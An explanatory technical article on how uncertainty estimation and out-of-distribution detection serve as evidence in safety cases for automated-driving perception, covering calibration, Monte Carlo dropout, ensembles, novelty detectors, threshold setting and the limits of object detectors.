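# Uncertainty estimation and out-of-distribution detection in safety arguments for driving perception

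## What a perception safety case claims and what counts as a silent failure

An automated vehicle uses perception software to detect what is on the road. Much of this software consists of neural networks that turn camera images into outputs such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead". These networks learn from labelled examples, but they return an output for any input, including inputs that resemble none of the examples. Two families of techniques are used to tell when to distrust an output. Uncertainty estimation attaches a measure of doubt to it, and out-of-distribution (OOD) detection flags inputs unlike the training data. Developers who have to argue that a vehicle is safe have offered both as evidence that a perception failure will trigger a warning, and that the warning will trigger a fallback such as slowing down, stopping or handing over to a driver.

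Suppose a vehicle with a pedestrian detector encounters an overturned trailer lying across its lane in fog, with the truck driver standing beside it. The training images showed no overturned trailers and hardly any fog. The detector might miss the truck driver, label an axle as a pedestrian, or detect the driver correctly but leave out the trailer, for which it has no class. A runtime monitor is meant to raise the alarm by checking inputs, internal activations or outputs while the vehicle drives. It may use calibrated confidence scores, repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off (Monte Carlo dropout), disagreement within an ensemble of networks, or a novelty detector that compares each input with the training data.

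### The claim and how a safety case breaks it down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls it the most widely used way of showing that a system meets its safety requirements. Developers derive the requirements for each component, such as the pedestrian detector, from those for the whole vehicle.

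Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s, turns such an argument into a diagram. The rules stand in the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), SCSC being the Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British community company. Claims are goals, and they sit in rectangles. A strategy explains how sub-goals support the goal above them, a solution points to an item of evidence, and context and assumptions hang off the side. For the monitor, a fragment might run as follows (the figures are invented):

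- **Goal G1:** The monitor flags, in time, the inputs that the perception network cannot handle.
- **Context C1:** The operational design domain (ODD), meaning the conditions in which the driving system is meant to work: motorways, up to 100 km/h, light fog included.
- **Strategy S1:** Argument over the steps from perception error to fallback.
- **Goal G2:** The monitor raises a warning for at least 99% of safety-relevant perception errors. *Solution:* results on labelled test images.
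- **Goal G3:** Every warning leaves the fallback enough time to finish. *Solution:* timing measurements from simulated drives.
- **Goal G4:** False alarms are too rare for needless braking to add unacceptable risk. (A hollow diamond under the box marks a goal that the author has left undeveloped.)
- **Assumption A1:** Errors on the test images resemble errors on the road.

The diagram represents the claim that G2, G3 and G4 together suffice for G1. The reader still has to judge whether they do, because, as the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group stresses, drawing an argument in GSN does not make it true. A sceptical reader would start with A1, because by definition it has no support in the diagram, and a tipped trailer in fog is the sort of image that nobody collected.

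G1 is seldom the whole safety case. A developer may argue that the network rarely errs, and separately that the monitor catches the errors that remain. Each of these lines of claims and evidence is called an argument leg. In GSN, a goal supported by two strategies needs both, so the second leg can't be treated as a backup in case the first fails.

### Four sets of inputs

"Cannot handle" in G1 could refer to any of four sets of inputs: those outside the ODD, those unlike the training data, those the network gets wrong, and those that endanger someone. The sets overlap, which is probably why people use them interchangeably, but no two are the same.

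Hodge and colleagues draw the first three as nested regions. The outermost, W, is everything the vehicle could encounter. Inside it lies C, the ODD, and inside C lies M, the part of the ODD the model covers. M has holes, labelled B, where training went wrong. Their example is a traffic-sign detector for the European market. A Chinese sign falls outside C. A rare sign with only a handful of training images falls inside C but outside M. A sign can also fall in B when developers tune training for the best overall score and the resulting model happens not to learn that sign. For a vehicle meant to drive anywhere (level 5 automation), C equals W, so no input is outside the ODD.

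Hodge and colleagues count the holes in B as out of distribution too. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, use a different definition that is more useful here. They count an input as in distribution if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, regardless of the network's output. Separately, they define the model scope as the set of inputs *x* for which *f(x) = Ω(x)*, where *f* is the network and *Ω* gives the true answer. An input from the training distribution that falls outside the scope is an in-distribution error, and a detector that only compares inputs with the training data has no basis for flagging it.

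Each boundary can fail to match the next. For example, training data can include images from outside the ODD. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) used a public dataset for detecting runways from a landing aircraft. Only about 64% of its 12,212 training images were within the range of positions and attitudes they had specified for the landing system. If they had also trained on the rest, over a third of the images familiar to the model would have come from outside the ODD. The trailer is the reverse case, because it is within the ODD but unfamiliar to the model.

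A network can also be right on unfamiliar inputs and wrong on familiar ones. When Guérin and colleagues brightened the test images of CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four. Nobody can say at which factor the pictures became OOD. If they were already OOD at two, a perfect OOD detector would reject about four right answers for every wrong one at that factor. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), an experimental study of how to set a monitor's threshold, notes that networks often misclassify some of the images they were trained on. It defines a good monitor as one that rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones, whether or not the input is familiar.

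Whether a perception error is dangerous depends on the situation and on how the error affects the vehicle's behaviour. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a missed pedestrian with a tree mislabelled as a street lamp, which may not change the vehicle's behaviour at all. It also cites work in which an obstacle detector's errors mattered only at certain speeds and distances. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2018) includes this distinction in the requirements. It uses a hazard analysis over the ODD to determine which facts the vehicle must perceive and how much uncertainty it can tolerate in each situation, so a big pothole counts as safety-relevant and slight roughness does not.

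The last mismatch, shown by the trailer, is an output that is correct but dangerous. A pedestrian detector that draws no box around a trailer is correct by its own labels, but the car will drive into the trailer if nothing else on the vehicle detects obstacles. Guérin and colleagues hold that a network cannot be correct about an object whose class it lacks. That is true of a classifier, which must pick one of its classes, but not of a detector that can draw no box. For G1, "error" therefore has to mean a departure from the information the vehicle needs, and a test that scores outputs only against the detector's label set will miss this case.

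### Two kinds of shift, two kinds of uncertainty

Fog causes a covariate shift, in which inputs look different but labels keep their meaning. The distribution of inputs *p(x)* changes, while *p(y|x)*, the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. A camera that has worked loose also causes a covariate shift, as does driving at night with a network trained on daytime images. The trailer is an example of semantic shift, in which a kind of object appears that the network has no class for.

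Terminology varies. Ferreira and colleagues use "novelty" for objects that belong to none of the network's training classes, such as a dog crossing the road when the network wasn't trained to recognize dogs. They reserve "semantic shift" for known classes in odd forms, such as an overturned truck. An overturned truck can therefore count as either, depending on whether the network has a class for trucks.

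Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. If fog hides a pedestrian completely, more training won't help the model detect him. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more data can reduce it. Hodge and colleagues pair epistemic uncertainty with semantic shift and aleatoric with covariate shift, and they point out that a vehicle may need to treat a blurred sign differently from a sign it has never encountered. Their advice is sound, but the pairing is too simple, because fog can cause both kinds of uncertainty. A network trained on few foggy images has epistemic uncertainty in thin fog, where a person is still plainly visible, and aleatoric uncertainty in thick fog.

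Neither kind covers everything that goes wrong. Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of perceptual uncertainty:

- how people define the concept ("pedestrian")
- which situations the developers gathered
- how much a situation hides
- the properties of the sensors
- disagreements and slips in labelling
- what the model learned
- whether operation resembles training

They suggest using confidence measures to assess the model and novelty detectors to check whether operating conditions match the training data. Both can miss errors that come from the labels. If the labellers regularly left out people half hidden behind vehicles, the network may learn to leave them out too, even on familiar images and without reporting high uncertainty.

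### Silent failures, missed warnings and false alarms

Given a definition of error, every input falls into one of four cases, depending on whether the output is right or wrong and whether the monitor warns. A silent failure is a safety-relevant perception error that the monitor does not warn about.

Dario and colleagues published enough to fill in the cells for their runway detector. They combined three monitors. One checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the ODD, one compared simple image properties such as brightness with the training images, and one looked for unusual values near the network's output. Scaled to 1,000 test images, their results come to:

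| | Warning | No warning |
|---|---|---|
| **Output wrong** | caught error: 97 | silent failure: 105 |
| **Output right** | false alarm: 311 | normal operation: 487 |

The missed-warning rate is the share of safety-relevant errors that raise no warning, here 105 of 202, or 52%. The false alarm rate is the share of correctly handled inputs that raise a warning, here 311 of 798, or 39%. The third monitor alone lowered the false alarm rate to 8% but missed 80% of the errors. These figures are for aircraft and count every missing, spurious or badly placed box as an error, whether or not it would have endangered a landing. A driving test that singled out safety-relevant errors would leave harmless errors out of both rates.

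Dario and colleagues report silent failures as a share of all images, so their headline figure is 0.105 (10.5%). This looks far better than the 52% missed-warning rate, though both figures are correct. The share of all images falls whenever the network improves, even if the monitor is useless, so only the missed-warning rate isolates the monitor's contribution.

Neither rate means much without the other, because a monitor that flags every image misses no errors. On the same runway images under the heaviest artificial fog, the monitor of image properties missed 4% of the network's errors but also flagged 94% of the images that the network handled correctly.

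### Why a high AUROC does not fix the missed-warning rate

Research on OOD detection mostly reports other numbers. A detector gives each input a score, and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random OOD input scores above a random familiar one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs that the detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD test inputs. Ferreira and colleagues list the reverse measure, which is how many invalid inputs the monitor catches when its threshold lets 95% of valid inputs through.

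A detector that scores each of 100 OOD images above all 1,000 familiar images has an AUROC of 1 and an FPR95 of 0. With its threshold set between the two groups, it flags all the OOD images and nothing else. If the network makes safety-relevant errors on 40 of the OOD images and 60 of the familiar ones, the detector warns of 40 errors and misses 60, a missed-warning rate of 60%. If 90 of the errors were on OOD images and 10 on familiar ones, the rate would be 10%. The AUROC is 1 in both cases because it measures only how well the detector separates OOD images from familiar ones, not whether it flags the network's errors.

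Scoring the monitor on errors instead of on OOD images removes that problem, but AUROC still averages over all possible thresholds, whereas the monitor in a vehicle has to use one. For example, with 10 errors and 100 correct outputs, a monitor might give its highest scores to five correct outputs, followed by all 10 errors and then the other 95 correct outputs. Each error outranks 95 of the 100 correct outputs, so the AUROC is 0.95. If an engineer can tolerate false alarms on 5% of correct outputs, the monitor can catch all 10 errors. If the limit is 4%, the threshold must be set above the errors, and the monitor catches none of them.

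FPR95 fixes the threshold at which a detector flags 95% of the OOD test images, so the remaining 5% is not a missed-warning rate. Even a low FPR95 may be too high. A camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 an hour, so an FPR95 of 5% would mean 1,800 flagged frames in an hour of ordinary driving. Hodge and colleagues advise developers to write the requirement as a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%, which testers can at least check. For that requirement to support G2, the true positives would have to be perception errors that matter for safety.

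## How calibrated confidence, dropout, ensembles and novelty detectors produce a warning

A monitor of this kind computes a score for an image or a detected object and raises a warning if the score crosses a threshold. Only the warning counts for the safety argument. Aravantinos and Schlicht (2020), in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, observe that a fault either occurs or does not, so a continuous uncertainty value is useful only for telling whether one has occurred.

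The techniques are easiest to follow for a classifier, which receives a picture of one object and assigns the object a class. A detector has to find the objects first, which adds another problem.

### Calibrated confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit *z*. A function called softmax turns the logits into positive values that add up to 1:

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

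The network predicts the class with the largest softmax value, and that value is its confidence. If the logits are 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for car, softmax yields 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so the network predicts "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.936. The simplest monitor warns whenever the confidence is at or below a threshold δ. It adds almost no computation, because the network computes softmax anyway. *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*, a white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS by Henne, Gansloser and colleagues, sets out this rule.

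This works as a warning to the extent that wrong outputs have lower confidence than right ones. Whether a confidence of 0.936 also means a 93.6% chance of being right is a separate matter. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. To estimate how far a network departs from this, they sort its test outputs into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of outputs that are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of outputs in each bin:

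ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Suppose a network produces 1,000 outputs. On 800 of them its confidence is 0.98 and 93% are right. On the other 200 its confidence is 0.65 and half are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.05 and 0.15, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.07, or 7%. This is typical of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, most of which had an ECE between 4% and 10%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, a 110-layer network had an ECE of 16.5%, and a five-layer network of 1990s design had 4.9%.

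The overconfidence comes partly from the training labels, which put all the probability on one class. Once a large network classifies nearly every training image correctly, further training raises its confidence because this still reduces the training loss. In one run that Guo and colleagues plotted, test error fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the predicted probabilities got worse.

Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides all the logits by a single number *T* before softmax. With *T* = 2, the pedestrian's confidence falls from 0.936 to 0.736, but the predicted class stays the same because the order of the logits doesn't change. The engineer chooses *T* by minimising the negative log-likelihood, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, on labelled images held out from training. The search takes a fraction of a second, and the method then adds only one division per logit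 in operation. On the 110-layer network, it reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A more flexible method that fits a matrix instead of a single number raised the ECE from 16.5% to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out images. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), a later comparison of model families, uses temperature scaling as its baseline because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration.

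Calibration would not improve a monitor's warnings in the example with 1,000 outputs. A threshold of 0.9 flags the 200 doubtful outputs, catching 100 errors and missing 56, a missed-warning rate of 36%. Perfect calibration would change the confidences from 0.98 to 0.93 and from 0.65 to 0.50, but any threshold between the two groups would still flag the same 200 outputs. The same is true of temperature scaling whenever there are two classes. Dividing by *T* never changes the order of the inputs by confidence, so an engineer could get any set of warnings available after scaling by using a different threshold before it. With more classes, the order can change.

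Calibration does make it possible to forecast the number of silent errors. The expected number is the sum of (1 − confidence) over the unflagged outputs. The uncalibrated network gives a forecast of 800 × 0.02 = 16 errors, and the calibrated one gives 800 × 0.07 = 56, which is correct. A safety case needs this kind of estimate. But the forecast concerns averages, so a network can be perfectly calibrated without its confidence helping to identify errors. If it gives every output a confidence of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, its ECE is zero, yet no threshold can separate its errors from its correct outputs.

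Softmax also has to divide a total of 1 among the classes the network knows. The axle of an overturned trailer gets shares of "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "car", but no share of "none of these", and one share can be large. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) sketches how softmax can give a probability of 1 to a point far from all training data, and theorists have since proved this tendency for common network designs. Temperature scaling does not prevent this. Guo and colleagues assume that the held-out images and the images seen in use come from the same distribution, so a *T* fitted in clear weather cannot be relied on in fog.

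### Repeated predictions: dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles produce several outputs for the same image and measure how much the outputs differ, because a single output can't show how much it depended on chance in training.

Dropout began as a way to prevent overfitting. During training, the software switches off a random selection of the network's units for each example, so that no unit becomes indispensable. Engineers normally turn dropout off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani leave it on:

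1. Run the same image through the network *T* times (here a count, not a temperature), each time with a fresh random selection of units switched off.
2. Average the *T* softmax outputs to get the prediction.
3. Measure the spread of the outputs and warn if it exceeds a threshold.

They justify this with a proof that training with dropout before every weight layer approximates Bayesian inference in a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that represents a distribution over functions rather than a single function. Each pass then amounts to sampling one function that is plausible given the training data. The sampled functions agree where the data constrain them tightly and can differ elsewhere.

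Gal and Ghahramani took a network trained on handwritten digits and tested it on an image of a 1 rotated in twelve steps, with 100 passes per step. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the rest as 7. On the middle images, the softmax value for "5" varied between passes across almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so a single pass could have returned "5" with high confidence.

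Developers build a deep ensemble by training several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, which makes the networks differ. They then run all the networks on each image and average the outputs. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell proposed this method for measuring uncertainty. They trained each network with a proper scoring rule, a loss that is lowest on average when the output equals the true probability. They also tried smoothing the predictions by adding training examples that had been altered slightly to make them harder.

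Two measures turn the set of outputs into one score. Write p⁽ᵐ⁾ for the output of member (or pass) *m*, M for their number and p̄ for their average. Predictive entropy measures the total doubt in the average:

H(p̄) = −Σₖ p̄ₖ ln p̄ₖ

It is 0 when one class has all the probability and, for two classes, at most ln 2 = 0.69 (in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Mutual information subtracts the doubt that each member has on its own, which leaves the disagreement between them:

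MI = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σₘ H(p⁽ᵐ⁾)

Suppose the members have to decide whether a shape in the fog is a pedestrian:

| Outputs (pedestrian / no pedestrian) | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| All members 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Half 0.99 / 0.01, half 0.01 / 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| All members 0.01 / 0.99, with a pedestrian there | 0.06 | 0 |

In the first row, the image is ambiguous and every member's prediction is uncertain, which is aleatoric uncertainty. In the second row, each member is confident but their predictions contradict each other, which points to epistemic uncertainty. Mutual information, unlike entropy, distinguishes the two rows, which makes it useful for deciding what further training images to collect. Using it as the only trigger for a fallback is dangerous, because the monitor would raise no warning in the first row, where every member's prediction leaves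 it unclear whether a person is in the road.

The third row is a silent failure. Its numbers are the same as those for an empty road on which every member is correctly confident, so no formula applied to these outputs could distinguish the two cases. If just one of the five members had given the reverse of the other four's 0.01 / 0.99, entropy would have risen to 0.51 and mutual information to 0.45.

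All members of an ensemble probably make the same mistake more often than they would if their errors were independent, because they learn from the same images and labels, including the labellers' regular omissions. Dropout passes even share their weights. The spread of the predictions also depends on design choices unrelated to the road. Gal and Ghahramani used networks with two types of unit to extrapolate a series of carbon dioxide measurements beyond the training period, and both predicted badly. Uncertainty grew with distance from the data in the networks with ReLU units, a common type, but stayed bounded in those with tanh units, whose output levels off.

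The usual objection to running repeated dropout passes in vehicles is the computation they require. Gal and Ghahramani drew their plots with 1,000 passes but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate, and they note that the passes can run in parallel, in the time of one. Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception*, nevertheless call the method unsuitable for systems with limited computing resources and real-time deadlines. Both points hold, because running passes in parallel saves time but not computation. Suppose one pass takes 20 milliseconds and the camera delivers a frame every 100 milliseconds. Ten passes in sequence take 200 milliseconds, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres, and ten in parallel need roughly ten times the processing capacity. If dropout acts only before the last layer, as in the digit experiment, the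 earlier layers can run once and only the end of the network has to repeat. An ensemble can't share layers this way, and it also multiplies training time and memory.

Henne and colleagues describe two substitutes that need less computation. One treats dropout as noise and calculates how it spreads through the layers in a single pass. The other, distillation, trains one network to imitate an ensemble. Plain distillation reproduces only the ensemble's average and loses the disagreement among its members, which was the reason for using an ensemble. A later version preserves this disagreement by training the single network to output a distribution over possible softmax vectors.

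### Novelty detectors

Novelty detectors measure how far the input lies from the training data, not whether the output is right. One type works on the image itself, using an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from that code. Developers train it only on familiar images and expect it to rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. The novelty score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², the summed squared difference between the pixels of the image and those of the copy. SMIRK, an emergency-braking demonstrator with a published safety case, uses an autoencoder. This method requires running a second network on every frame, and it can miss unfamiliar images that are easy to rebuild. Thick fog, for example, leaves so little detail that an autoencoder may copy the image well, even though the fog hides the pedestrians.

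Another approach models the probability density of the training images directly and flags images with a low likelihood as novel. Henne and colleagues report that such models detect novel images less well than other detectors, even when they fit the training data well.

Most detectors therefore work in feature space, which means on the activations of a late layer of the perception network. Nitsch and colleagues use the logits. After training, they compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these values for each class. In operation they take the class that softmax prefers and measure the Mahalanobis distance from the input's features **x** to the mean of that class:

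d = √((**x** − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (**x** − μ))

The covariance matrix scales the distance to the spread of the class. Say a class has two uncorrelated features with standard deviations of 3 and 1. An input 3 units from the mean along the first feature has a distance of 1, and an input 3 units away along the second has a distance of 3. If the class follows a Gaussian distribution, d² follows a chi-square distribution, so 39% of familiar inputs would lie closer to the mean than the first input, and 99% closer than the second. Nitsch and colleagues also tried cosine similarity, which compares only the directions of **x** and μ, and it was among the best scores in all their experiments. Both calculations take very little compute compared with running the network.

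Real features may not form Gaussian clouds, and a nearest-neighbour detector does not assume that they do. It stores the features of the training images and scores a new input by the distance from its features to the *k*-th closest stored set. This requires memory and search time. A million stored objects with 512 four-byte features each take up about two gigabytes.

A distance measure can't use details that are missing from the network's features. Training a network to tell pedestrians, cyclists and cars apart doesn't require it to keep details that don't help with that. If the trailer's wheels and flat sides activate the same features as a car, the trailer's distance from the mean of "car" will be small.

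The energy score goes back to the logits and uses something that softmax throws away, namely their overall level:

E = −ln Σₖ exp(*z*ₖ)

Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give the same softmax values as logits of 14, 11 and 10, but the energies are −4.07 and −14.07. The energy score is based on the idea that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weak logits and so a higher energy. It takes no more computation than softmax, but it isn't always an improvement. *ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) compared scores on a detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. When each threshold was set to let 95% of known objects pass, 74% of unknown objects also passed with the energy score, compared with 45% with plain softmax confidence.

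Some methods change the training instead. In outlier exposure the developers add images that belong to none of the classes, with a second loss term that rewards a uniform output on them:

L = L_in + L_out

Here L_in is the usual classification loss on familiar images, and L_out is the cross-entropy between the network's output on an outlier image and a uniform distribution over the classes. The only change at run time is that softmax confidence should be lower on unfamiliar inputs. It is hard to find training outliers that resemble the ones a vehicle will meet, so Nitsch and colleagues use a generator network to create them. With each batch, the generator learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real but that lie on the boundary between the classifier's classes, and the classifier learns to give those images uniform outputs.

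Training on synthetic outliers teaches a network to detect those outliers, but not necessarily real unknown objects. An earlier lidar method, which Kösel and colleagues use for comparison, creates synthetic outliers by randomly resizing known objects. It let 37% of the real unknown objects pass on one version of the detector and 67% on another, compared with 46% for plain softmax confidence on the latter.

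Recent monitors use features from large pretrained models, on the reasoning that a model trained on a vast range of images retains distinctions that a driving network loses. One approach runs a pretrained vision network alongside the perception network and applies a feature distance to its output, which requires an additional network pass per frame. Another uses CLIP, a vision-language model trained on captioned images, which maps images and text into a common space. An image counts as unfamiliar if it is not close to any of the texts that name known classes.

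*ALOOD* brings this to lidar without running CLIP in the vehicle. During training, Kösel and colleagues write a sentence for each labelled object, such as "This object is a pedestrian", sometimes with its position and size. CLIP's text encoder turns the sentence into a vector **t**. A small add-on network learns to map the detector's features for that object to a vector **v** close to **t**. In operation the monitor compares **v** for each detected object with stored vectors for the known class names:

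s = ‖**v**‖ · maxᵢ cos(**v**, **t**ᵢ)

The monitor flags the object if *s* falls below the threshold. At the setting that lets 95% of known objects pass, 37% of unknown objects also passed, compared with 45% for softmax confidence. Language seems to contribute less to this improvement than the design suggests. When Kösel and colleagues removed the size and position of the detected box from the monitor's input, the share of unknown objects that passed rose to 46%.

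### How engineers set the threshold

Scores come on different scales. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, the maximum entropy depends on the number of classes, and a Mahalanobis distance has no upper limit, so nobody can choose a sensible threshold from the formula alone.

The common way to set a warning threshold uses only familiar data. The engineer scores held-out inputs that the network handles correctly, then sets the threshold to give an acceptable false alarm rate. With 1,000 such inputs and a tolerance of 1%, the ten most suspicious inputs would trigger a warning. This controls the false alarm rate as long as driving resembles the held-out data. It doesn't control the rate of missed warnings, because the threshold was chosen without any examples of the network's errors.

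To control missed warnings, the engineer needs examples of errors. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider it most promising to define thresholds for the faults that matter and count how many of those faults the monitor detects on a test set, regardless of whether the uncertainty value is realistic. The share detected is called diagnostic coverage in ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety in road vehicles, and the missed-warning rate is 100% minus that share. Aravantinos and Schlicht also want the faults separated by consequence, so that "misses a pedestrian" and "takes a car for a pedestrian" are separate entries that can have different thresholds.

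Goal G2 in the example safety case requires a warning for at least 99% of safety-relevant errors. To support it with 95% statistical confidence, the monitor would have to catch every one of 299 independent errors, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. If it misses one, the test needs more errors. Thirty consecutive frames of the same overlooked pedestrian are closer to one independent error than to thirty. The engineer must not tune the threshold on the errors used as evidence.

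Some published figures are calculated with a threshold chosen after the test scores are known. Nitsch and colleagues state that their "detection accuracy" assumes the best possible threshold given the scores of both the familiar and the OOD test inputs. A developer who doesn't know what will turn up on the road can't choose that threshold in advance, so the figure is an upper limit.

Calibrated confidence also lets the warning threshold be set from the relative harm of silent errors and false alarms. If a silent error is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, a warning is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is below 19/20 = 0.95. Calibration changes the warnings when the threshold is set this way. In the example with 1,000 outputs, the monitor passes 800 of them before calibration because their stated confidence is 0.98, although only 93% of them are right. After calibration, these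 800 fall below the threshold and the monitor flags all 1,000 outputs, which is the correct decision for that network given the relative harm.

Engineers can also require several suspicious frames in a row before the vehicle reacts. This filters out momentary false alarms but delays every true warning. At ten frames per second, three frames take 0.3 seconds, in which a vehicle at 100 km/h travels about 8 metres.

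### Detectors and segmentation networks

An object detector proposes many candidate boxes, each with class scores and coordinates, and then discards those with low scores. When several remaining boxes overlap, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the one with the highest score and deletes the others. The planner, which chooses the vehicle's path, receives only the boxes that remain after this step.

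Each surviving box carries two kinds of doubt, about its class and about its position. The scores described so far deal with the class. For the position, the network can output a variance σ² alongside each coordinate *f*(*x*) and learn both with the loss

L = (y − *f*(*x*))² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²

where *y* is the true coordinate. A large σ² makes an error cheaper through the first term and costs something through the second, so the network does best by giving a large variance only where its errors tend to be large. Dropout and ensembles get more complicated, because software has to work out which boxes from different passes belong to the same object. Henne and colleagues report that running non-maximum suppression first spoils the position estimate, as it deletes the overlapping boxes whose scatter held the information.

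A low score also has a different effect in a detector than in a classifier. A classifier with low confidence still returns an output, which the monitor can flag. When a detector gives the truck driver in the fog a score of 0.3 and the cut-off is 0.5, it discards the box along with the score, which was the only sign of doubt. The planner then treats that patch of road as empty.

A threshold on box scores, whether of confidence, entropy or distance, cannot produce a warning about an object for which the network proposes no box. Kösel and colleagues mention that a detector may misclassify a deer, or fail to detect it, if it never encountered one in training. Their monitor can flag the deer only if the detector Misclassifies it. Nitsch and colleagues tested their method on pictures already cropped around each object, so their test assumes that the object has been detected. Guo and colleagues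 suggested that a car should rely more on its other sensors when the network can't confidently predict the presence or absence of an obstruction, but an ordinary detector gives confidence scores only for the boxes it draws and none for the absence of an object.

A monitor for missing boxes therefore needs a signal that doesn't depend on those boxes. It can check the discarded candidates and warn about those just below the cut-off. It can also compare the members of an ensemble. If three out of ten produce a box around the truck driver, the monitor can detect the disagreement, provided that the software that merges the boxes doesn't discard those three. If none of them produces one, there is no disagreement to detect. The monitor can also check for lidar reflections where the camera network reports no object, but this adds a second sensor with its own weaknesses.

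A novelty detector that scores the whole image doesn't depend on boxes either, but a small object hardly affects its score. A pedestrian 30 metres away might cover 110 by 35 pixels, less than 0.2% of a 1920 by 1080 frame. Even if an autoencoder reconstructs the pedestrian very badly, the error averaged over the frame barely rises. Fog is much easier to detect this way than a pedestrian because it alters every pixel.

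Segmentation networks avoid the problem of the missing box because they assign a class to every pixel. Each pixel of the trailer has a softmax output, and repeated passes also give it an entropy and a mutual information, whatever class the network assigns. If the network labels the trailer's flat side "road" or "sky" with high confidence in every pass, there is no warning, as in the third row of the table. If the scores do indicate uncertainty, the monitor has to distinguish the trailer from many other uncertain pixels. A frame of that size has about two million pixels, so a false alarm rate of 0.1% per pixel leaves about 2,000 flagged pixels in an ordinary image, many of them probably along the edges of objects, where the class is unclear. Developers can group neighbouring flagged pixels and ignore small patches, but a minimum size of 4,000 pixels would also exclude the pedestrian at 30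 metres, and a lower minimum would let through more false alarms.

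## What safety arguments and standards ask these techniques to show

Safety arguments use uncertainty scores and novelty detectors to support at least five different claims, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

1. The score helps developers find gaps in the training data.
2. Acting on the score removes a measured share of the network's errors under named shifts, such as fog.
3. The network's probabilities are accurate enough for the planner to use.
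4. The vehicle recognises when it leaves its ODD.
5. The monitor flags unknown inputs at a stated rate.

The order is only rough, because a rain sensor or a map is enough to check some ODD limits. But evidence for one claim rarely supports the next. A score that takes all night to compute on recorded images may be good at finding gaps in the training data, even though it is too slow to use for braking.

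### How the proposal developed

Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, sketched a GSN argument for a camera-based object detector that helps a car avoid collisions. The top goal is that the residual risk from "functional insufficiencies" is acceptable, meaning the risk from a detector that works as built but isn't good enough. Uncertainty appears lower in the argument as one of several possible sources of evidence. They suggest that high uncertainty on a particular kind of vehicle could reveal a shortage of training images. They also propose comparing the mix of objects the car detects on the road with the mix its developers assumed. They leave it to later research to show that any of this works.

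In the same year, Rowan McAllister and colleagues made a more ambitious proposal based on Bayesian deep learning, the family of methods that includes Monte Carlo dropout. They wanted each component of the driving software to estimate its own uncertainty and pass the estimate on, so that the planner would receive information about uncertainty in perception.

Czarnecki and Salay then wrote limits on uncertainty into the safety requirements, as the first section described. They treat perception as a form of measurement. Engineers who measure physical quantities cannot know the true value, so they have largely stopped stating accuracy as a number and estimate uncertainty instead. Czarnecki and Salay leave open how a safety case would argue that a detector stays within its limit.

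In *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020), Willers, Sudholt and colleagues at Bosch listed nine safety concerns about perception networks, including unreliable confidence. They call confidence information "a vital enabler of a safety argument" because it lets established safety measures work with a neural network. If the network's confidence is low, the vehicle can rely more on other sensors, start an emergency manoeuvre or hand over to the driver. Their table lists reliable confidence as a remedy for five of the nine concerns, including unrepresentative data and rare critical situations. That is a lot to expect of one measure, especially as they concede that nobody has settled how to tell whether a confidence measure is reliable enough for automated driving.

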